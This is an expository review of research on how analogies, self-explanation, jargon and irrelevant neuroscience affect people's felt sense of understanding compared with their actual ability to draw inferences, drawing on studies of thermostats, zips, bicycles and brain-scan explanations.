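# Felt and actual understanding from analogies, from electricity to language models

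## Feeling that one understands and being able to predict

An analogy explains an unfamiliar thing by likening it to a familiar one. People compare electric current to water in a pipe, the eye to a camera, and chatbots to parrots. A good analogy lets people work out things about the unfamiliar case that nobody has told them. But an analogy can also make people feel that they understand without making them any better at predicting what will happen.

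The home thermostat is an everyday example. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their houses. One of them, a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill, thought the thermostat was "pretty simple really". He believed that turning the dial farther made the furnace put out more heat, just as pushing a gas pedal farther gives the engine more fuel and speeds up the car.

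In most heating systems, the furnace runs at one constant rate, and the thermostat is a switch that turns it on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The gas-pedal picture is therefore wrong for radiators and forced air, the systems that Bremer discusses in *When mental models grow (c)old*. Suppose the house is at 55°F and Bill wants it at 68. Someone who reasons from the gas pedal will expect the air to reach 68 sooner if Bill turns the dial to 85, and will be wrong. The same person will expect the house to burn more fuel at a higher setting, and will be right, though for the wrong reason. A warmer house uses more fuel because it loses more heat to the outside. Kempton estimated from a few small surveys that between a quarter and a half of Americans use at least part of the gas-pedal picture.

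We can ask of any analogy, including the gas pedal, whether it raises the feeling that one understands and whether it raises the ability to answer new questions. Bill's interview cannot answer either question, because nobody knows how he would have felt, or what he would have predicted, without the analogy. Answering them requires comparing two groups of people, one whose explanation includes the analogy and one whose explanation leaves it out. There are four possible results: the analogy may raise only the feeling, only the ability, both, or neither.

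| | Ability rises | Ability does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeling rises** | The analogy teaches, and people notice | People feel they understand more than they do |
| **Feeling does not rise** | The analogy teaches, and people do not notice | The analogy makes no difference to either |

A group of psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago has found three of the four combinations in experiments. In *When Analogies Harm* (2018), Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues gave students science texts with and without analogies. In their first experiment, the analogies changed neither the students' ratings of their own understanding nor their test scores. When the researchers revised the texts and integrated the analogies into the explanations, scores rose but ratings didn't change. The worrying combination appears in later work on geology textbooks, *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions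 of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, in which Wiley, Griffin and colleagues report that simple analogies inflated students' ratings without improving their understanding.

### Feelings, ratings and scores

The *sense of understanding* is the feeling that one grasps how or why something happens. Philosophers disagree about whether this feeling is any evidence that an explanation is true. From here on, *actual understanding* means the ability to draw correct inferences about new cases, as measured by a test. A *judgment of understanding* is a person's own rating of how well they understand something or how they will score on a test of it. For instance, Wiley and colleagues asked their students after each text how many of five questions they would get right.

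Researchers use judgments because they have no direct way to measure the feeling, but a person's judgment can differ from what they feel. Bill found the thermostat simple, yet in the same interview he called himself "ignorant" about how such devices work, because he could not repeat the technical explanation somebody had once given him. He nevertheless had a detailed picture, which he used to run his heating. Ratings can also reflect things that have little to do with understanding. When Wiley and colleagues asked students what they had based their predictions on, nearly two-thirds named superficial cues, such as how interesting the text was or how much of it they could remember.

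The test also has to be chosen with care, because somebody who has read Bill's explanation can answer "What did he compare the thermostat to?" from memory, whether or not they can predict what a thermostat will do. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, wrote both recall and inference questions for the same texts. According to one text, more than half of the world's volcanoes encircle the Pacific. One recall question is how many lie on the perimeter of the Pacific, which readers can answer from that sentence alone. One inference question is where a volcano is least likely to occur. The text never gives the answer, the middle of a continent, so readers have to infer it from a passage that puts most volcanoes on the edges of continents, along island chains or under the sea. Other inference questions require readers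 to apply a claim to a new situation, or to work out what would happen if one link in a causal chain were missing.

There is good evidence that recall questions and inference questions measure different things. Letting students keep the text open during the test substantially improved their answers to recall questions but did little for their answers to inference questions. Scores on the inference questions correlated at .52 with how well another sample of readers answered open-ended questions about how and why things happen, while the correlation for recall questions was only .06. When students had no information about what kind of test to expect, their predictions matched their recall scores better than their inference scores. By default, readers seem to rate how well they will remember a text, and remembering a text is a poor guide to whether they can reason from it.

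Even inference questions have to cover several cases, because people with a wrong picture sometimes answer correctly where people with a better one don't. Kempton describes a rival to the gas pedal analogy, in which the thermostat is a little person who feels the cold and works a switch. This is much closer to the real mechanism. Yet one woman reported that her husband, who thought along those lines, insisted that turning the heat down at night saved no fuel, since the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning. He was wrong, and Bill would have answered that question correctly.

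### Overconfidence and relative accuracy

Once researchers have a prediction and a score for each of several texts, they can compare the predictions with the scores in two ways. Suppose two people read three texts, each with a five-question test.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A predicts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reader A scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reader B predicts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
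| Reader B scores | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

*Overconfidence* is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the score. Reader A's prediction is one question too high every time, so A's average overconfidence is 1. Reader B's prediction is two too low on the first text, right on the next and two too high on the last. These errors cancel, so B's average overconfidence is 0.

*Relative accuracy* is the correlation, within one person, between predictions and scores across the texts. It shows whether people can tell which texts they understood best. The calculation uses each prediction's difference from that reader's average prediction and each score's difference from their average score. For reader A, the differences are +1, 0, −1 for both predictions and scores. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 2. Dividing this by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, √(2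 × 2) = 2, gives +1, a perfect match. For reader B, the differences are −1, 0, +1 for predictions and +1, 0, −1 for scores, so the correlation is −1, which means B's predictions put the texts in the reverse order of B's scores.

So the reader with no overconfidence on average has the worse grip on what they know. If both have an hour left to study, A will go back to the third text, which is the right choice, while B will go back to the first, the one B already knows best. A's trouble is a different one: with every prediction too high, A may well stop studying too early. Neither number can be worked out from the other. If A had predicted 5, 4 and 3, overconfidence would double and relative accuracy would stay at +1. (Some studies also report "absolute accuracy", which is the average size of the gap with its sign ignored. By that measure A is off by 1 and B by about 1.3.)

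Real readers do badly on both counts. In *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?* (Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025), 54 students read six long textbook passages and overestimated their scores by 1.19 questions out of five, or about 24 percentage points. Relative accuracy in studies of this kind is usually around .27, according to Wiley and colleagues, so people judge which topics they have understood only somewhat better than chance. This correlation is a limited measure, because most studies calculate it from only four to six texts per person and it is undefined for anyone who predicts the same score every time. Wiley and colleagues had to drop seven of their first 90 students for that second reason.

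### How an analogy produces predictions

These findings measure how analogies affect people but don't explain how anyone gets from a gas pedal to a claim about a furnace. The standard account of that step is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). The familiar thing is the *source* (Gentner calls it the "base"), and the unfamiliar thing it is meant to explain is the *target*. The *mapping* specifies which parts and relations in the source correspond to which in the target. When a teacher says a hydrogen atom is like the solar system, the solar system is the source, the atom is the target, and the mapping pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron.

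Gentner's main claim is that an analogy carries over relations but not attributes. An attribute belongs to one object, such as the sun being yellow, while a relation holds between two or more, such as a planet revolving around the sun. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner and Gentner (1983) remark in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* that objecting that the nucleus isn't "yellow and hot" would miss the point.

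But the sun is also hotter than the planets, and "hotter than" is a relation. Why does nobody carry that over, when "more massive than" carries over easily? Gentner's answer is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference called *systematicity*. In the solar system the connections come from the physics of gravity:

F = G·M·m / R² = m·a = M·A

Here F is the force between sun and planet, G is a constant, M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, R is the distance between them, and A and a are their accelerations. The force on both bodies is the same size, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet goes around the sun. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would have to go around the planet. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. A change in mass, distance, force or revolution forces a change in the others. Temperature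 is not in the equation, so the analogy leaves out "hotter than". Gentner thinks hearers need not know the equation for the analogy to work, as long as they have a rough idea that these things depend on one another.

The atom obeys an equation of the same form, except that the strength of the pull depends on electric charge instead of mass. Mass still determines how much each body moves. So the sun's mass corresponds to the nucleus's charge when we calculate the pull, and to the nucleus's mass when we calculate how much it moves. A student who is told only that an atom is like a solar system has a lot to work out. This may help explain why, in the scores from Wiley and colleagues' first experiment, the solar system seemed to be the only one of five analogies that had not helped, and they dropped it from the next experiment.

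The mapping yields guesses. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, stresses that these inferences come with no guarantee, and that people have to check them against what they already know about the target. The solar system analogy would suggest that an electron follows a definite path, as a planet does, but quantum mechanics rules that out. The gas pedal analogy fails in a similar way. Pedal maps to dial, engine to furnace and speed to heat, which suggests that the farther you turn the dial, the more heat the furnace puts out. That relation holds for cars but not for furnaces.

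Gentner and Gentner raise a more basic doubt about whether people who talk of electricity "flowing" reason with the analogy or only borrow its words. If they only borrow the words, changing the analogy should not change their conclusions. Gentner and Gentner tested this with rival analogies for electric circuits.

A reader can also transfer a feeling of familiarity from source to target without transferring the relations. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley suggest that this may happen when a familiar object appears in the middle of a hard passage. One of the textbook analogies in the geology research likens a continental glacier, which spreads outward from its thickest point, to honey poured onto a plate. Everybody knows honey, so the sentence is comfortable to read, but it may give the reader little more than a familiar image. A longer version explains that the honey is too weak to stand up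 as a column, so it flows out in all directions into a wide, thin layer. With that relation, a reader can start to reason about what ice will do when it piles up.

### Language models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a huge network of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Anyone can talk with it, but nobody can tell what it will do by looking through its billions of numbers, so people explain it with things they already know, such as autocomplete, a parrot, a blurry photograph or an actor. Like other metaphors, these have sources, targets and mappings. They also have a *track record*, which is how the predictions people drew from them before the outcome was known compare with what happened.

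## Zips, toilets and bicycles: the illusion of explanatory depth

An analogy relies on something people already know, but people often understand familiar things less well than they think. Most adults have used zips and flush toilets all their lives, and many would say they more or less understand them. They may change their minds when asked how the slider makes the teeth of a zip lock together. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's tendency to overrate their understanding of how something works until they try to explain it.

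### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil had people rate their understanding of everyday devices, explain a few of them, and then rate those few again. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the steps:

1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 (a shallow understanding) to 7 (a deep, expert understanding).
2. They rate how well they understand each device on a list.
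3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of some of the devices and rate their understanding of those again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber, and give a third rating.
5. They read a short expert explanation and rate once more how well they had understood the device before they read it.
6. They rate how well they understand it now.

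According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding of 48 items and explained four of them. One of the two training examples was a crossbow. Wilson reports in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that this example included pictures and showed what explanations worth a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like.

Across the studies, ratings dropped strongly each time people re-rated what they had known, and people were often shocked by their own ignorance, as Ylikoski (2009) relates in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. A more recent replication gives an idea of the size of the drop. For *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh (2023) asked 51 undergraduates to explain five devices, telling them to state "how each step causes the next step in one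 continuous chain". The average rating fell from 4.23 before the explanations to 3.54 after them, or about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. Not everybody lowered their rating, and the devices differed a good deal:

| Device | Lowered their rating | Did not change it | Raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip | 65% | 20% | 16% |
| Piano keys | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Car ignition | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Can opener | 41% | 39% | 20% |
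| Flush toilet | 39% | 29% | 31% |

The toilet is a popular example of the illusion, but it was the only one of the five for which the average drop in confidence was not statistically significant. Nearly a third of the students were more confident after explaining it.

Rozenblit and Keil also ran the same test on facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and narratives such as the plots of films. Ratings did not fall for procedures, and fell much less for facts and narratives. If people overrated all their knowledge equally, ratings should have fallen about as much for cooking pasta as for zips. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that knowledge of how things work is special.

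### Why a zip seems easier than it is

Along with familiarity, how many of a device's parts people can see was one of the best predictors of high ratings and overconfidence in the 2002 studies. In Ylikoski's summary, Rozenblit and Keil's explanation is that people mistake what they can work out while looking at an object for what they remember about it. When you hold a can opener, you can turn the handle and watch what the wheel does, so it is easy to overlook that you could not describe the mechanism without looking at it.

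People may also confuse levels of explanation. Somebody who can say that the brakes slow the car down has a real explanation, at the level of what the parts are for. Below that level are the brake lines and pads, and below those are further mechanisms. People who understand the top level may assume that they understand the lower ones too. Everyday English adds to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press and isn't interested in radio waves.

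Lack of practice also contributes to the illusion. Everyone has had to recall facts and follow procedures, and has found out whether they could. People seldom have to explain how a zip works, so they have few past failures to learn from. They also have little idea what a complete explanation would look like, so it is hard for them to test themselves in private.

Later researchers have added that people confuse their own knowledge with other people's. Wilson describes experiments in which participants read about made-up phenomena and rated their own understanding higher when the experimenters told them that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI systems could strengthen this effect, since they make almost any explanation easy to get.

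Visible parts matter for analogies because a good source is usually something people can picture. Griffin and colleagues give the example of a boat that rises in the water as the crew unloads it, which geology textbooks use to explain how a region of the earth's crust rises over thousands of years as it loses rock. The crust rises too slowly to watch, but readers can easily imagine the boat. The inflated sense of understanding that comes with visible objects may then carry over to the crust. The boat can still help readers who don't know the physics of floating. If they know that a lighter boat rides higher, they can predict that the crust will rise, but not by how much.

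### A test with bicycles

Overconfidence is a judgment minus a test score, but Rozenblit and Keil's main comparison subtracts one self-rating from another. The drop between the ratings shows that people changed their minds about how well they understood zips. It shows that the first rating was too high only if we assume the second was more accurate. That is plausible for someone who has just tried and failed to write an explanation. But a person could also write a decent explanation, notice that it has gaps, and lower a rating that was right to begin with. Another person could write confident nonsense and leave the rating unchanged.

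Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, added the missing test of performance in 2006, using bicycles. She gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then tried to choose the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that nobody would fail just for being bad at drawing. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. A common one was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

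In the first group of 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, 44% made at least one such mistake in the drawing and 40% made one with the pictures. Before testing a second group of 94, Lawson told them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers. They did no better, and 60% made a mistake in the drawing. Nearly all the people in her studies who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride, and almost half of them owned a bicycle. Only 9% of 68 keen cyclists got the drawing wrong, so the task itself was not confusing.

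Lawson also tested 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them, and only 16% made a mistake in the drawing. This is good evidence that people look at the object to see how it works when they need to, and never store the mechanism in memory. They feel they know the mechanism because they can see it whenever they look.

This is partly a test of visual memory, like asking people which way the head faces on a coin. People have to remember the direction of the head because it makes no difference to what a coin can do. But a chain around the front wheel makes a bicycle unusable, so anyone who could reason from what the chain does could rule that picture out without remembering any particular bicycle.

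Lawson's participants rated their knowledge of bicycles on a seven-point scale before and after the task. The average rating hardly changed, falling from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second, even though many people made a mistake that would have stopped the bicycle from working. People who rated themselves higher did make fewer mistakes, with correlations of around .4, so the ratings partly reflected what people knew. But the size of a drop in ratings is a poor guide to how little people understand.

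### Function or mechanism

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that the first rating is high because of how the experimenters ask for it. The original instructions ask people how well they feel they understand each device. Somebody who knows what a zip is for and how to use it could fairly answer 6. The next task asks how the parts move each other, and the same person could then fairly answer 3. Both ratings may be accurate, because the person is answering a different question each time.

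To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 undergraduates rate 15 objects and then explain two of them, a zip and a hand-operated air pump. Some students got the original instructions, and the others were asked to rate how deeply they understood the devices' physical workings. The second group's ratings fell much less after the explanations, and the difference between the groups was 0.6 standard deviations. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz regard the illusion as eliminated for the pump and reduced for the zip.

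This fits Rozenblit and Keil's idea that people confuse levels of explanation. But if a few words of instruction remove most of the confusion, many participants probably misunderstood the question more than they overestimated their knowledge of zips. Still, nobody reminds us in everyday life to consider the physical mechanism before we decide that we understand something, so the vague question may be more realistic.

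The same experiment included a comparison task resembling the use of analogies. Before explaining a device, some students listed things that are close to it but lack something important, then completed sentences about how each was similar and different. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz hoped this would draw attention to causal relations, as Gentner's theory suggests comparison can, and so lead to better explanations and higher second ratings. Instead, the ratings fell further than they did among students who had only described what the device looks like. Many students compared the zip with buttons, Velcro and staples, which all "hold things together", but rarely explained how any of them does it. Comparing devices only by what they are for does little to show how they work. But no independent rater scored the explanations, so it is also possible that the comparison improved them while making the students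 judge themselves more strictly.

### Explaining a piano and doubting a speedometer

On the usual account, the second rating falls because people discover gaps in their knowledge of zips when they try to explain one. The standard procedure can't test this properly, because participants re-rate only the devices they have explained. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) had each of their 240 participants rate six devices, explain one of them, and then re-rate all six.

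People's ratings of how well they understood the device they explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60, and their ratings for the other five fell from 3.99 to 3.45. For example, people thought they knew less about speedometers after trying to explain how a piano key produces sound or how a sewing machine works. The similarity between devices made no detectable difference. These results are hard to explain if ratings fall because trying to explain a device reveals gaps in what people know about it, as the usual account holds. Failing to explain a piano key can't reveal much about what someone knows about speedometers.

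Meyers and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people lower their ratings simply because they rate twice. They had a control group type out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. They also told participants from the start that "understanding" meant being able to give the whole causal chain, which addresses part of Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's objection. The control group's ratings fell by 0.19 points, compared with 0.36 for the explained device and 0.44 for the unexplained ones, so roughly half of the drop came from something other than explaining. A third experiment, which mixed devices with subjects such as earthquakes and immigration, gave the same pattern with a smaller drop for the explained item.

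Wilson objects that these participants gave all their second ratings on one page, which encouraged them to compare the explained device with the others. But the result was similar in Wilson's own experiment, where people explained six devices and rated twelve. Ratings fell even more for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. In a second experiment, part of the drop lasted for a week.

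Meyers's doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, proposes that failing to explain something makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Evidence for the first effect comes from explanations that Meyers had ChatGPT score for quality. The more a person's first rating exceeded the quality of their explanation, the further their rating tended to fall, but only for the item they had explained.

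The thesis also complicates the contrast between mechanisms and other knowledge. Meyers found the illusion for the plots of familiar films, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little of it, and like them found none for common procedures. But when Meyers put common procedures on the same list as the other items, the illusion disappeared. The drop in ratings therefore depends on what else is on the list, so it can't measure only what people discover about zips.

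The difference between the two effects matters to anyone who hopes to correct overconfidence by having people explain things. If a failed explanation lowers every rating by half a point, overconfidence shrinks but relative accuracy doesn't change, so people are no better at telling which topics they need to study. Only the effect specific to the explained item could help them with that.

### Feeling complete

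Wilson and Marsh wanted to know what people notice about their own explanations that makes them lower a rating. They asked their students afterwards what percentage of the possible information they had produced, whether they had included the big, important parts and the small details, and how much of what they wrote was accurate. Two coders also counted the causal links in each explanation, such as a user pressing down on a handle.

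Ratings fell most among students who thought their explanation was incomplete, who thought they had left out big parts, and who had written fewer causal links. Missing details made no difference, and neither did doubts about accuracy once the researchers controlled for completeness. The students seem to have judged their understanding much more by whether their explanation was complete than by whether it was true. One weakness is that they answered these questions after giving their second rating. Someone who had already decided that they didn't understand zips might have called their explanation incomplete for that reason, although Wilson and Marsh think this unlikely.

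If people judge their understanding by how complete an explanation seems, that would explain why they can remain confident in a wrong one. Bill, for example, thinks a thermostat works like a gas pedal. His explanation goes all the way from the dial to a warm house, and nothing in it feels missing to him.

### After the expert explanation

At the end of the procedure, participants read the expert explanation and rate their understanding of the device again. Their ratings climb back to where they started, and sometimes higher. Rozenblit and Keil treated the rise as a check that people had read and understood the explanation. Griffin and colleagues think it may be the same illusion coming back. People generally overestimate how well they have understood an explanation they have just read, as the psychology students did with their geology passages, and there is no obvious reason why an expert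 account of a zip should be an exception.

Griffin and colleagues use Wilson and Marsh's results to suggest how this could happen. How complete the students thought their explanations were correlated at only .33 with the number of causal links in them, so their judgments probably rested partly on superficial qualities such as length. The expert's version is longer than the reader's own attempt and has no obvious gaps. Readers may raise their ratings because the explanation is complete, whether or not they could now reason with it. If so, writing an explanation removes the illusion only temporarily, and reading someone else's fluent paragraph is enough to bring it back.

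This argument relies on an analogy between geology texts and devices, which may not hold. A zip is much simpler than the earth's crust, and some readers of a short, clear explanation surely do learn how it works. We can't tell how many from the ratings, or from the question about the mechanism, because participants answer that question before they read the expert explanation. The simplest remedy would be to ask them a new question about the mechanism afterwards.

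## Irrelevant brain science that makes explanations more satisfying

People who rate their understanding higher after reading an expert's explanation may have learned something from it, so a cleaner test is to add information that teaches them nothing. In 2008 the psychologists Deena Skolnick Weisberg and Frank Keil and their colleagues added irrelevant sentences about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. People without advanced training found the explanations more satisfying with these sentences. Psychologists call this the *seductive allure of neuroscience*.

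### The curse of knowledge and the frontal lobe

Weisberg's team used 18 findings, including the "curse of knowledge". People read a list of facts that about half the population knows, said which ones they knew, and estimated how many others would know each one. Their estimates were too high for the facts they knew. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of others did too.

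Participants read either a good or a bad explanation of each finding. The good explanation of the curse of knowledge is that people have trouble switching to the point of view of someone who may not know the fact, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. Each explanation also had a version with an added sentence about the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with slightly edited wording. Its version of the sentence begins "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry" and goes on to link this circuitry to self-knowledge.

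All thinking involves some part of the brain, so learning which part doesn't tell us why people guess too high instead of too low. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added jargon mostly restates the finding in neuroscience terms. A reader can use the good explanation, but not the mention of the frontal lobe, to predict something new, for instance that teachers will overestimate how much beginners know about their subject.

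Eighty-one novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts rated how satisfying each explanation was on a scale from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, and Väth and colleagues give the average ratings as 0.88 and −0.28. The brain sentence raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not experts'. Experts found good explanations less satisfying with the sentence.

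These participants rated the explanations rather than their own understanding, and the two ratings may differ. Some philosophers still cite findings like these to argue that the sense of understanding is poor evidence of truth.

### Length, jargon and prestige

In the 2008 materials, the explanations with brain science were always longer than those without, and people tend to prefer long explanations. Other researchers had padded the short versions to correct for this, but the padding might have put readers off. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore also shortened the brain-science versions to match the others. More than 300 students and online workers rated four of the items. Brain science raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and extra words raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. The two effects were independent,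 so length probably accounts for part of the original result but not all of it. The quality of the explanation had about three times the effect of either, as good explanations averaged 0.58 and circular ones −0.13.

In a second experiment, 255 people compared good and circular explanations directly. They generally picked the good one, except when only the circular one contained brain science.

The effect doesn't depend on technical terms. In their third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared plain mentions of the brain, such as "brain scans", with technical ones, such as "fMRI imaging" (functional magnetic resonance imaging, which produces pictures of brain activity). Ratings from 159 people did not differ between the two.

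But technical terms can produce a similar effect without any mention of the brain. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was roughly that crushing candy can result in visible light. A version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Across topics, adding jargon raised average satisfaction with circular explanations from about 2.8 to 3.5, although readers did not find them easier to understand. Adding jargon to complete explanations, which for the candy described each step from the crushing to the light, made them harder to understand and no more satisfying.

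Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Participants did rate circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon. Jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying, and apparent expertise can't explain this because jargon made the source seem more expert for complete explanations too. Readers weren't learning from the terms either, because invented words such as "dryholysis" worked as well.

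The advantage of jargon shrank when people tried to answer a follow-up question that required the missing steps. It also shrank when they wrote their own explanations, as one might expect from the illusion of explanatory depth. A general loss of confidence can't be the cause of this second drop, because after writing, people lowered their ratings of the explanations with jargon by 0.42 points but slightly raised their ratings of those without it.

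If a sentence about the frontal lobe also seems to fill a gap in an explanation, that would explain why it mainly helped bad explanations in the 2008 study. Whether the words are technical may not matter much, as long as they sound like the missing mechanism.

Readers might instead be impressed by the prestige of neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues tested this in *Superfluous neuroscience information makes explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing* (2015) by adding irrelevant information from neuroscience and other fields to explanations of psychological findings. Neuroscience raised ratings more than social science or prestigious "hard sciences" did. They suggest that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. Weisberg and colleagues object that information from the other fields may have seemed less relevant to a psychological finding,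 which would have lowered the ratings of explanations that included it.

### Explaining things by their smaller parts

More broadly, people may like any explanation that refers to smaller components or more basic processes. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor ordered six sciences from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They added irrelevant information from the next science down to explanations in each one. Since physics was last, they added information about smaller particles or more fundamental forces to its explanations.

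One biological finding they used was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation is that the lizards are defending their territory, and the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad explanation is that the lizards are seeking mates, and head-bobbing is common in the mating season. Hopkins and colleagues added a sentence about hormones to both explanations, which begins "Aggressive behavior is known to be associated with elevated levels of testosterone".

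The 259 participants gave explanations an average rating of 1.04 without the lower-level information and 1.26 with it, again on a scale from −3 to +3. Ratings rose in five of the sciences, but only the rise in psychology, the case researchers already knew about, was statistically significant on its own. In social science, where the added information came from psychology, ratings fell from 1.13 to 0.90.

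The study also provides some evidence that prestige does not explain the effect. Participants rated neuroscience higher than biology on a combined measure of rigor, difficulty and prestige. If people were responding to prestige, adding biological information to neuroscience explanations should have made them less satisfying, but if anything it made them more satisfying.

The lizard item has a flaw that may have inflated the effect. Its bad explanation mentions aggression only when the hormone sentence is included, which gives readers a hint of the true explanation. Readers who prefer that version may therefore be reasoning sensibly. Experts had confirmed that the bad explanations explained nothing, but it is hard to write additional information that is truly irrelevant.

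### Brain scans and photographs of rainbows

Also in 2008, the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that a picture of a brain made people think better of the reasoning in a piece of research. One study they invented found that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that television could improve math skills. Readers rated the research more highly when it came with a brain image than with a bar chart. But the brain images also contained more evidence for the conclusion, because they showed that the two activities activated similar areas within the lobe, while the chart gave only the total activity.

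The finding did not hold up well. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with the same materials, combined the results with the original data, and estimated that a brain image raises agreement with an article's conclusions by 0.07 points on a four-point scale. In further experiments described by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, brain scans made research more interesting to readers but did not change how they judged its reasoning. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues likewise found that pictures added nothing to the effect of a written sentence.

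Photographs that explain nothing can change how people rate their own knowledge. *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People's Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes* (Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments in which people judged how well they understood processes such as how rainbows form or how helicopters fly. Before a third of the questions, they saw a related photograph for one second, and before the rest they saw a gray box. A photograph of a rainbow doesn't show how light bends to produce one. In the first three experiments, the photographs raised ratings by about 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 6. In the next two, people could answer only yes or no, and they claimed to understand about 7 percentage points more of the processes that came with photographs.

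Cardwell and colleagues tested whether the photographs taught people something or at least made them think harder. They selected photographs that looked unhelpful and had 100 people write explanations of the processes, half of them with photographs. A rater who did not know which explanations came with photographs scored their depth on a seven-point scale, and the photographs made a difference of only 0.02 points. Another 256 people rated their knowledge 0.11 points higher with most of these same photographs. The rater scored depth and not accuracy, so the test is a limited measure of actual understanding, but the results show no sign that people learned anything.

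Cardwell and colleagues suspect that photographs bring related thoughts to mind more easily, and that people mistake this ease for knowledge. In the two experiments for which they analyzed response times, people answered between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds faster after a photograph. People could also believe that photographs help them learn. Because the experiments compared photographs with a gray box, they can't show whether the photograph has to be related to the process.

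The photographs resemble the barest textbook analogies, such as the comparison of a glacier to honey. But participants in the photograph experiments had no text to read, and in most of the experiments the researchers told them they would never have to explain anything. Textbook readers have more to base their judgments on, so a picture may affect them less.

### Sixty experiments and several failures

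*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with neuroscience is higher than about 60% of the ratings without it, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

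The results varied considerably between experiments, and the average effect was 0.20 without eight outliers. In the remaining experiments, brain science had an effect of 0.28 on ratings of satisfaction, quality and the reader's own understanding, but only 0.09 on how far people agreed with the material. It also affected mock jurors' verdicts less than it affected satisfaction. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so it is less secure than a planned comparison. Journals may also have published too few studies without significant results, since only one of the four unpublished studies Bennett and McLaughlin found had a significant result.

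Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis measured only ratings or verdicts. One of them, by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah in 2014, also tested whether people could find the flaw in a psychological study they read about in a news article. Brain information raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations but did not help them find the flaw. Bennett and McLaughlin conclude that irrelevant neuroscience increases people's sense of understanding without changing how much they actually understand.

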